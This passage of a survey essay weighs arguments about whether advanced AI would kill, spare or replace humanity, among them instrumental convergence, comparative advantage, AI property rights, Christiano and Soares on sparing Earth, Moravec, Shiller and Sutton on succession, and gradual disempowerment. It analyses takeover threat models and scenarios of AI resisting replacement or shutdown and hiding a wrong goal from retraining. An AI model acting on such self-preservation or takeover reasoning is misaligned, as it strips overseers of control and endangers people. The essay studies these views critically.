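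Defenders can reply that nobody will choose a machine's desires at random. Companies want machines that make money or discover drugs, and more resources help with both, so an average over all possible desires may understate the danger. But companies also choose goals with customers in mind, which supports the critics. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not limit a machine's use of resources. A machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips might finish them and then use ever more resources to check its count. He acknowledged that this happens only if checking requires giving up nothing else the machine values. Even a slight preference for leaving people alone could be enough to stop it.

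Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help machines with many different goals, that many machines would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Only the third describes a threat to humanity, and it needs much more support than the others. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines with states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care a little about foreigners. But fear of retaliation also restrains states, and it would not restrain a machine that nobody can stop.

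Thorstad's scruples restrain him, but the indifference view concerns a machine that has none, so his example does not refute it. The example does show that much depends on whether training gives machines some regard for people, which none of the five premises settles.

### Ants

Stephen Hawking gave a popular version of the argument when he answered questions on Reddit in 2015. He wrote that an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the ants will drown. He did not want humanity to be in the ants' position.

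The comparison with ants shows that a powerful being can kill weaker ones without malice, even in the course of a worthwhile project, but it is a poor guide to extinction. People have flooded, ploughed and paved over anthills for thousands of years, and ants are still among the most numerous animals on Earth. They survive because they are small, live almost everywhere and need little that people want. Large animals that compete with people for land have done much worse, and humans are more like them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is a better comparison. It died out in 1627 after people had hunted it and taken over its grazing land.

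Ants also cannot talk to the engineer and, like Vinge's rabbits, took no part in designing him. People can test their machines and change them before the machines become powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this advantage is smaller than it looks. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet foods because these were rich in energy, but their descendants now enjoy sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, engineers can reward one thing in training and end up with a machine that pursues another. The parallel is imperfect because natural selection has no foresight, while engineers can inspect a machine, notice that it has the wrong goal and retrain it. However, they must first recognise the problem, and a machine that protects its goals would have a reason to hide it.

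### What depends on an explosion

The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence do not concern how fast machine intelligence develops. An intelligence explosion is relevant mainly to the premise that people could not stop the machine. Bostrom's boldest claims concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would need to get far ahead before others caught up. He wrote that competition between superintelligences would complicate their reasons for acting in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

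*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. Suppose capability can be measured on an agreed scale and one developer is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's machine is about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leader's machine is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The ratio stays the same at any steady rate, so rapid progress alone does not increase it. For the ratio to grow, the doublings have to speed up or the leader has to use its advantage to hold the others back.

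If progress is gradual, people have more chances to discover that a machine has the wrong goal while it still depends on them. It is also then unlikely that any single machine could overpower everyone else, and a machine that attacks people risks retaliation from other machines and from governments. This makes the story of one paperclip machine taking over the world much less plausible.

Indifference remains a danger, however. Amadori and colleagues describe a route to extinction in which people slowly hand over the economy, politics and the rest of society to AI systems, without any sudden attack. People would first become unnecessary for work and later unnecessary to the machines, perhaps over decades. Competition between the machines would not necessarily protect people, because the rivals could all be indifferent to them, just as two mining companies fighting over a hill may both be indifferent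 to the ants on it.

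## The view that machines would keep humans because they are useful or valued

The paperclip machine treats people well until it can do without them. Some writers think that a real machine would need people for much longer than this story suggests, or would have other reasons to keep them. It might benefit from their work or from trading with them, or it might care about them, if only slightly.

### Who would run the power stations

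An AI system runs on chips that people design, in buildings that people cool and repair. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a September 2026 essay in Live Science, adds that AI also needs electricity, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of which are scarce and fragile. A genuine superintelligence might realise that it depends on humanity, "at least for the foreseeable future", and that destroying its industrial support would be self-defeating. It might also act cautiously because it knows the physical world only second-hand, from texts, videos and recordings.

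The essay also uses this dependence to argue that people could stop a hostile machine by cutting off its supply of power or chips. The two arguments conflict, because a machine that needs people has a reason to keep them, but if they can switch it off, it also has HAL's reason to get rid of them. It would do best to keep the workers it needs and prevent people from switching it off.

Dependence also protects people only if the machine understands what it depends on. The essay's main concern is "incomplete intelligences", which pursue narrow aims with access to critical infrastructure and may do harm out of ignorance. Such a machine could wreck the grid that powers it, much as Čapek's robots set out to kill everyone without first securing the formula they needed to make more robots.

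In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a book published in 2026, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines a moderately clever AI deciding what to do with people. It makes them its servants and lets them believe it is serving them. It has them build power stations, manufacture advanced chips and mine rare earths, which is too messy a job for robots. They also carry phones that record what they say, and give the AI control of their weapons. Stock's joke is that people already do all this, and that many of the brightest neglect their families to do it. He asks why any superintelligence would want to get rid of such cheap and willing help. Butler had also expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs.

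Stock adds that humans and AI would have little reason to fight over the Earth, because AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. Sunlight is plentiful in space, but a vacuum is a good insulator. A computer there can lose heat only by radiating it away, so a large one would need enormous radiators. The factories are also on Earth, so a machine would have good reason to stay there at first.

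Stock raises the best objection himself, in the same extract. If a superintelligence grew tired of people, he writes, it could wait a hundred years. People would go on serving it, and together they would mass-produce intelligent robots to run the factories and do everything else humans now do. Then the superintelligence would turn itself off, and "the world would go dark". Stock does not expect this to happen, but his scenario shows how machines that at first needed people to survive could leave people unable to survive without them, like the inhabitants of Forster's underground rooms.

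Even before then, the machines probably wouldn't need all eight billion of us. They would need miners, electricians and chip engineers, and the farmers and teachers who support them. This argument gives the machines no reason to keep someone too old to work, or a village that supplies nothing to the chip industry. The machines could also use threats to make people work, as Colossus did.

An intelligence explosion would shorten the time that machines depended on people, but would not eliminate it. Even if a program became far more intelligent within a week, people would still have to build its next power station and the first of the robots that eventually took over such work. The argument for keeping humans because they are useful is therefore strongest in the early years and loses its force once robots can mine, build and repair without help.

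### Trade with a machine that does everything better

People might still have something to sell to machines that outthink them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect humans to remain better than machines at some tasks, such as folding laundry, for a while. They doubt that the human lead in physical work will last very long, so they rely mostly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

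Imagine that in an hour a machine can write 100 mathematical proofs or cook 100 meals, and a woman can write one proof or cook ten meals. Both want some proofs and some meals.

| | Proofs in an hour | Meals in an hour | Proofs given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Woman | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine cooks ten times as fast as the human, but it gives up a whole proof for every meal it cooks, while she gives up only a tenth of one. Both gain from trading at any rate between one and ten meals per proof. At five meals per proof, she can cook for an hour and trade her ten meals for two proofs, when she could have written only one in that time. The machine gets the ten meals for two proofs instead of giving up ten proofs to cook them itself.

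The machine would still benefit from the trade if it became better at mathematics. If it could write 1,000 proofs an hour, and ten in the time it took to cook a meal, it would gain even more by trading proofs for her meals. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might give people something in return for maintaining its computers, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, because steering a repair robot would take computing power away from the search. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for that computing power.

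But the example ignores the land and energy needed to keep the woman alive. Suppose these resources could run a second machine that also cooks 100 meals an hour. Whoever controls them can get ten meals an hour from her or 100 from the machine, and so gains 90 meals an hour by letting her starve. Comparative advantage still holds, since two parties who both exist and keep what they have can gain by trading. But it does not follow that keeping both alive is the best use of resources. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 with the example of horses, whose work was not always worth the price of their hay after cars arrived.

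She could lose the resources without anyone stealing them. If she rents them from a landlord, the machine's operator can outbid her, because the operator can offer up to 100 meals an hour and she can offer at most ten. If she owns them, she can rent them to the operator for 50 meals an hour, which makes her rich enough never to cook again. She is safe if she has a claim to resources that the machine or its operator will respect, whatever her labour is worth.

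Salib and Goldstein describe a similar limit, which depends on the resource the machine is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it is limited less by time than by the chips and electricity each copy needs. If energy is scarce, people compete with the machine for it, and the machine has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". If chips are scarce, people don't compete for them, because nobody needs an AI chip to stay alive. The machine can then save its chips for its own purposes and pay people in food or energy to do other work. They think such trade could last a very long time, however intelligent the machine became. That is possible, but a machine that can turn energy and raw materials into more chips would presumably keep making them until energy became scarce.

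### Legal rights for machines

A powerful machine might have more reason to respect human property if the law also protected its own. At present, companies own AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A machine that can plan therefore has a reason to resist being replaced, and the company has a reason to act first.

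They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side may attack the other. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points, and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 points each. If neither attacks, they get 6,000 points in total. But whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack.

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right would benefit the machine but leave humans worse off, and humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Humans and machines could then make many small deals, each worth three points to each side. After 1,667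 deals, each side would have earned 5,001 points, more than it would get from a successful attack.

This result depends on the machine being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. But if each deal is worth only 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to 3,000 points (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking is always better. They also model victory as a single prize, whereas a machine that seized the cook's land would gain 90 meals every hour from then on. They accept that their scheme would fail if people no longer had anything the machine wanted.

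They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about people, but in both cases the two sides had roughly equal abilities, and neither could have replaced the other with something ten times as productive.

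Salib and Goldstein would not give machines every right that humans have. A right to improve themselves could quickly make machines far stronger than people, which would change the payoffs and undermine trust in the other rights. A right to copy themselves without limit could have the same effect, and a right to privacy would let them develop new abilities unseen. The proposed peace therefore depends on preventing an intelligence explosion, or at least on keeping machine power from growing faster than the law can manage. The proposal would still give the law a means of control that it now lacks, because a court can fine a machine that owns property.

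### Half a billionth of the sunlight

A machine might also spare people who were of no use to it, because doing so would take so few of its resources. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence could surround the Sun with collectors, leave a gap for the Earth and still capture nearly all the energy. Keeping human bodies running takes even less. At about 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 billion watts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes far more.

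In the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that a truly indifferent machine would not leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. It could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. Even if it never touched the Earth, the planet would freeze once the collectors were in place.

In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have considered the amounts involved. He guessed that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because rapid industrial growth would make the planet uninhabitable, and he thought that avoiding this might slow the machine by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the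 machine spared people. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and pointed out that people willingly spend more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought that a mind with messy preferences could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it, since he would also have to want to.

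This is a good answer to the people Yudkowsky had in mind, who claimed that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone, whether or not they cared about it, because the Solar System is so big. It does not refute Christiano, who assumes the machines have a small wish to spare us and asks how small it could be and still save us. The comparison also slightly favors Yudkowsky's side, because Arnault could not afford to give $77 to everyone in the world, which would cost over $600 billion, whereas a machine would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky could reply that sparing the Earth would still mean giving up whatever else the machine might do with the same energy.

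Writers disagree about whether a machine would care about people even a little. Soares thinks that making a machine care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right values. It might care about something that only resembles humanity and replace people with a version it prefers. Dog breeding is a precedent. People liked dogs, and they bred these descendants of wolves into pugs, many of which have trouble breathing.

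Christiano has pointed out elsewhere that humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, and that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. No one designed humans to be kind, so kindness may not be a rare accident. One example cannot show how common kindness would be among machines, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that machines would have none.

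Even so, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought sparing people could require a much larger sacrifice during a war between machines, when a delay of a few days might lose one side most of what it was fighting for. A weak machine might also kill people to make its threats believable, and a strong one might dislike humans or want the whole Earth as a data centre. His argument therefore works best for a machine that has already defeated all its rivals. Soares fears that even this machine would kill people to stop them from building a new rival. Another participant in the discussion on *But why would the AI kill us?* answered that the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

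### Moral insight and deliberate design

Some philosophers expect more than this slight regard, because they think that reason leads to concern for others. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. In his account, early humans had to justify their conduct to the rest of their group, and "because it benefits me" persuaded nobody else, so they looked for impartial reasons. Their descendants then had trouble explaining why concern should stop at their own tribe or species.

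The philosopher Steve Petersen applied a related idea to machines in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017). If human-friendly goals are too complicated for programmers to write down, a superintelligence will have to learn its goals, and therefore reason about them. Petersen thinks it would then see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents, and might begin to take theirs into account. Good's Meta-Golden Rule for the treatment of inferiors requires the same kind of impartiality.

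The classic objection comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. Häggström's paperclip machine, which is unmoved by moral arguments, is a modern illustration. Even if there are objective moral truths, a machine might not act on them. About 62 per cent of philosophers in a large 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that such truths exist.

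Singer's account also begins with social animals that already cared about their relatives and needed the goodwill of their group. A machine that nobody can punish or exclude may never have to justify itself. Even an impartial machine might not favour humans, since Singer argues that belonging to a particular species does not matter morally. It could consider human interests fairly and still decide that other interests outweighed them.

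Designers could instead try to build concern for people into machines. In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He observed that a mother and her baby are a rare case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. Soares agrees that a machine that cared about people in the right way would not kill them. He notes that many horses survived the arrival of the car because some people enjoy having them around. But he argues that the machine would have to prefer humans to anything else it could make from the same materials, and he thinks nobody knows how to build a machine that does.

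Designing a machine's values is a more practical hope than relying on its moral insight, because it does not require settling any ancient dispute about reason. But builders must know what they want a machine to value, and their training must produce that value, not just the behaviour that normally goes with it. Everyone who builds a sufficiently powerful machine must also succeed, unless the first good one can restrain the rest. Hinton's comparison with a mother shows how hard it is to know what a machine should value, since a mother often overrules her child for its own good. She expects the child to grow up and make its own decisions, which Williamson's humanoids never expected of the people they looked after.

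In an intelligence explosion, the machines' concern for people would also have to survive many generations of redesign. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous one's concern, about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred generations. But this loss need not happen. A machine that really valued people would have the same reason to protect its values as the paperclip machine has, so it would check its successors carefully for any loss of concern. It would be just as careful to preserve any mistake its builders had made about what was good for people.

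## The view that being replaced by machines is no loss

Some people who expect machines to outdo humans, stop needing them and eventually replace them think this could be good. They reason that minds and the lives they lead are what matter, whatever their species. Machine minds could live longer, understand more and suffer less than human ones. Each generation of people already dies and leaves the world to another, so in their view it should not matter much if the next one consists of machines. The last two humans in Campbell's "The Last Evolution" console themselves with a similar thought.

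People who hold this view disagree about what should happen to the humans alive at the time. Some imagine humanity dying out gently over centuries or turning itself into machines, while others seem prepared to accept a takeover.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988), whose title is his name for intelligent machines. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that robots would match reptiles by 2010 and humans by 2040, and would then design their own successors. The reptile-level household robot he predicted was not on sale by 2010, but his argument does not depend on the dates.

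He thought people would first enjoy a long retirement. Robots would do every job, voters would tax the robot companies, and governments would pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until people received pensions from birth. The robots would have no vote and would obey built-in laws like Asimov's. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to leave the Earth and give up their legal rights as a human, in return for enough money to settle in space.

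People in this scheme are unnecessary for work and live very well. In space, however, a company's machines can carry on after the parent firm on Earth has failed. With no voters to supervise them, they rewrite themselves and compete, and the winners consume any that fall behind. Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, that Moravec expected these machines to want the Earth as well. Moravec said that humanity would not last long after that, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

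Moravec refused to call this a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not make humans extinct, just as children do not make their parents extinct. He also expected them to be curious about their ancestors and to re-create human civilisation in simulation. When Platt asked about people who did not want this progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

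The comparison with children fails if machines take over by killing humans. Children usually inherit after their parents have died of old age, and parents would not be reassured by a child who planned to kill them sooner, even painlessly. Simulating the dead would make up for their deaths only if a copy of a dead person is that person, which philosophers dispute.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a gentler route. He expected people to replace their worn-out organs and then parts of their brains, until they had turned themselves into machines. He thought human minds badly needed the improvement. Experiments suggested that people can learn and remember no more than about two bits a second, so someone who studied for twelve hours a day over a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.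 A mind that ran a million times faster than a brain would do roughly a year of thinking in half a minute. Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children", and he saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

A person who changes one part at a time, as Minsky proposed, may well survive, so no one need die in the process. But many people did not want to do this. When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long.

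### Shiller's argument for dying out

The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange for their own species to die out. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give an artificial mind anything of moral importance that a natural mind has, including consciousness. Natural selection shaped people for survival rather than happiness, and he assumes that engineers can leave out much that spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

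Shiller's main step concerns what we owe future generations. Most people agree that it would be wrong to get rich by ruining the climate for them. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer in the ruined climate would otherwise never have existed. They therefore cannot complain that the policy made them worse off. If ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because it leads to worse lives, whoever lives them. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should make future lives much better when we can do so with little sacrifice.

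Shiller then points out that resources are limited. Suppose a valley can support either 1,000 people whose lives score six out of ten, or 5,000 artificial beings whose lives score nine. By Shiller's reasoning, the people of the valley should leave it to the artificial beings instead of having children.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, though he does not claim that having children would be wrong. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to about eight million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny.

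Shiller also answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection give life depth, he argues, designers can include the right amount in artificial beings, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but he thinks starting afresh would be easier, and perfected humans would still need farmland. If variety is valuable, artificial beings could vary more than people do, and a few humans could remain for variety's sake.

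The weak point in Shiller's argument is the assumption that people and machines must compete for resources. If machines can live on the sunlight that misses the Earth, people could create vast numbers of happy ones and go on having children. Shiller could reply that machines would make better use of the Earth's share too. But by that reasoning, each generation of machines would also have to be replaced as soon as it could build a much better one. He might accept this, though it shows how little weight his principle gives to anyone's wish for their own kind to continue.

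The philosopher John Danaher takes that wish more seriously in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to create them alongside human children, or as insurance in case humanity dies out from some other cause, but not a reason to stop having children.

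### Sutton, Page and the AI industry

The best-known defender of succession among today's AI researchers is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession". Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a Toronto conference that year that giving advanced AI systems autonomy one day may be desirable and even necessary.

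In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should go. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

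The last step is less certain than he makes it sound. The cleverest people do not reliably end up in charge, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how governments used it. A superintelligence might have a much larger advantage, but that depends on what people let it control. Sutton also accepts that succession would not be good just because it was inevitable. He told Patel that some outcomes would be bad, and that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship would not make him comfortable about handing them power.

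Sutton went further in remarks published in a Wall Street Journal essay in October 2025, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if people were really holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". This is in tension with what he told Patel, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

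The most famous quarrel on the subject was between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Business Insider's account, in which Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk retold the story in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

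Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and the quarrel supported his account of why he had founded the company, so his word alone is not strong evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) confirms Page's general outlook, but not the remark about extinction. In the Wall Street Journal essay's retelling of the book, Page argued passionately that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let the best minds win.

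Letting the best minds win is also a poor way to choose a successor, because a contest selects for whatever helps to win it. Grey goo could defeat humanity without having a mind. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses "worthy successor", a phrase that Moravec had used in 1993, to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not qualify, even if it defeated humanity easily. In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco on what a worthy successor would be like.

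It is hard to know how many people in the industry share these views. In the essay, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, reports that AI researchers often say at dinners and parties that people should get out of the way. His impression was that few really believed it, but that those few held very influential positions.

### Would the successors feel anything?

If machines feel nothing, replacing people with them would leave nobody to enjoy the better lives that were supposed to justify the replacement. In 1879, George Eliot's narrator imagined such a planet, where activity continues but nothing feels.

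Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness very reasonable and does not claim to settle the matter, but he offers a short argument against it. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, engineers could combine them into a creature that acts just as we do, and it would be hard to deny that the creature has experiences. Minsky, who was less patient with such doubt, wrote that every proof that machines cannot feel is circular because it assumes "some magical spark that has no detectable properties".

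These are fair reasons to think that some machine could be conscious, especially one that copies the brain closely. They are much weaker reasons to think so of a machine that engineers design for other purposes, or one that has rewritten itself to win a competition in space. Moravec suggested that a robot could be programmed to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, and he asked how anyone could then prove otherwise. But if its makers programmed it to say so, its saying so is not evidence, and a lack of disproof is not enough to justify handing over the Earth to machines.

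A defender of this view might answer that replacing people is worth the risk that machines are not conscious. If machine lives would be ten times as good as ours, and there is a one in five chance that machines are conscious, then replacing people is on average twice as good as keeping them. However, this calculation leaves out the option of replacing people later. Waiting a century to learn more about consciousness would use up very little of a long future, whereas a mistaken extinction would be permanent.

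### Killing and consent

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. People can object to a machine takeover without being speciesist. A man who kills a sickly pensioner so that a happier family can have the house does wrong, even though everyone involved is human, because the pensioner has a claim to his own life that the family's happiness does not override. A machine that killed people to make room for better minds would wrong them in the same way. Anyone who accepts this argument should also oppose killing a conscious machine to make room for people.

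Shiller's proposal respects this claim, because everyone lives out a natural life. People who are never conceived lose nothing, since there is nobody to suffer the loss. Moravec's takeover violates the claim, however quick and painless it is.

Moravec thought people would consent to being replaced through what they chose to buy. In the interview with Platt, he said that they would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that talks like a person and has their interests at heart. But someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to the end of the human race, any more than the manufacturers who ordered robots in *R.U.R.* had, and neighbours who bought nothing have agreed to even less. Sutton remarked that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments either. He is right, but people do not consent to one danger just because they have no power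 over another.

If everyone were free to refuse being replaced by machines, some humans would probably remain. Even if only one person in a thousand insisted on keeping humanity going, that would be eight million people, and their descendants could multiply again. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to have children, so he could not justify stopping them.

The gentle versions of replacement also happen slowly. Over three centuries, people could find out whether the machines were conscious and kind, and start having more children if the machines were not. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would not give people that chance, and the resulting machines might take over whether or not they were worthy successors.

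## The view that people would make other people unnecessary

Machines could leave most people powerless while doing exactly what their owners tell them. If machines work better or more cheaply than people, firms stop needing workers, and governments can do without those workers' taxes and perhaps without their service as soldiers. The people who own or command the machines then have less reason to look after everyone else. None of this requires a hostile machine or an intelligence explosion. K. Eric Drexler had already raised a similar possibility, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

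### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems brought the idea to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the same Wired essay in which he rejected a shield against grey goo. He recalled meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where one passage troubled Joy more than the rest.

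In this scenario, computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make their own decisions. They would hand over one decision after another to get better results, without having to surrender or lose a war. Eventually they would depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Alternatively, people might keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite would have it. Unlike today's elites, this one would not need other people's work, so the masses would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind-hearted elite might keep them healthy and occupied with hobbies, and treat anyone who became dissatisfied, but the masses would have the status of domestic animals.

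Joy then told his readers that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Kurzweil's book names Kaczynski only on the next page, and Joy used to hand the book to friends and watch their reactions. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning" of this one passage.

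This argument is not wrong just because a murderer made it, but it has a gap. Being unnecessary does not by itself put people in danger, and the same was true of the islanders who no longer had to turn the key. The elite would also have to be cruel, afraid of a revolt or short of something that other people were using.

Joy found a reason of this last kind in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec recalled that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would similarly make matter, energy and space too expensive for people. He added that governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots. People's survival would then depend on who controlled the government.

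Most of Joy's essay is about a different danger. Joy feared that a small group could use genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics to kill on a huge scale, because all three can produce things that copy themselves and require knowledge more than rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the treaty of 1972 extended to other countries. He wanted inspections and an ethical oath for scientists.

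The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme anyway. Relinquishment also suits weapons better than it suits redundancy. A government can close a laboratory that breeds anthrax, but no single invention makes workers unnecessary, and each buyer gains from the purchase, as in *R.U.R.*

Brown and Duguid, who studied how people and organisations use technology, answered Joy with an example from the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. They thought such forecasts extrapolate from the technology alone and leave out how societies resist, regulate and redirect it. This is a fair criticism of Joy, who wrote far more about machines than about institutions. But it is reassuring only if institutions go on serving people,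 which more recent writers doubt.

### What keeps institutions on people's side

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer two reasons why economies and governments give people as much of what they want as they do. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A customer can buy coffee even if nobody involved cares about her, because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too.

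Kulveit and colleagues think that people overlook this second protection because they have never lived without it. It would weaken roughly as follows:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to master soon, which makes replacing them easier still.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. As households lose their share, firms have less reason to make what households want.
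3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. The companies that profit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have stopped them.

Suppose educating a child costs $100,000 and raises the taxes she pays over her lifetime by $200,000. Even a government that cares only about revenue would build the school. If machines do all the work, her education adds nothing to tax revenue, and the school will stay open only if voters insist on it or someone in power cares about her.

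Soldiers are a more drastic case. In 1917, troops in Petrograd mutinied when their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Obedient machines would not have mutinied. The danger in this case is the obedience that Good wanted from his machines. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence but may live well. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell to 5 per cent, people would be five times as rich as before. In the absolute kind, people might not be able to meet their basic needs, which could end in extinction. This could happen even in an economy that looked richer than ever, if whoever commanded the other 95 per cent outbid people for land, energy and food, as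 in Moravec's free market.

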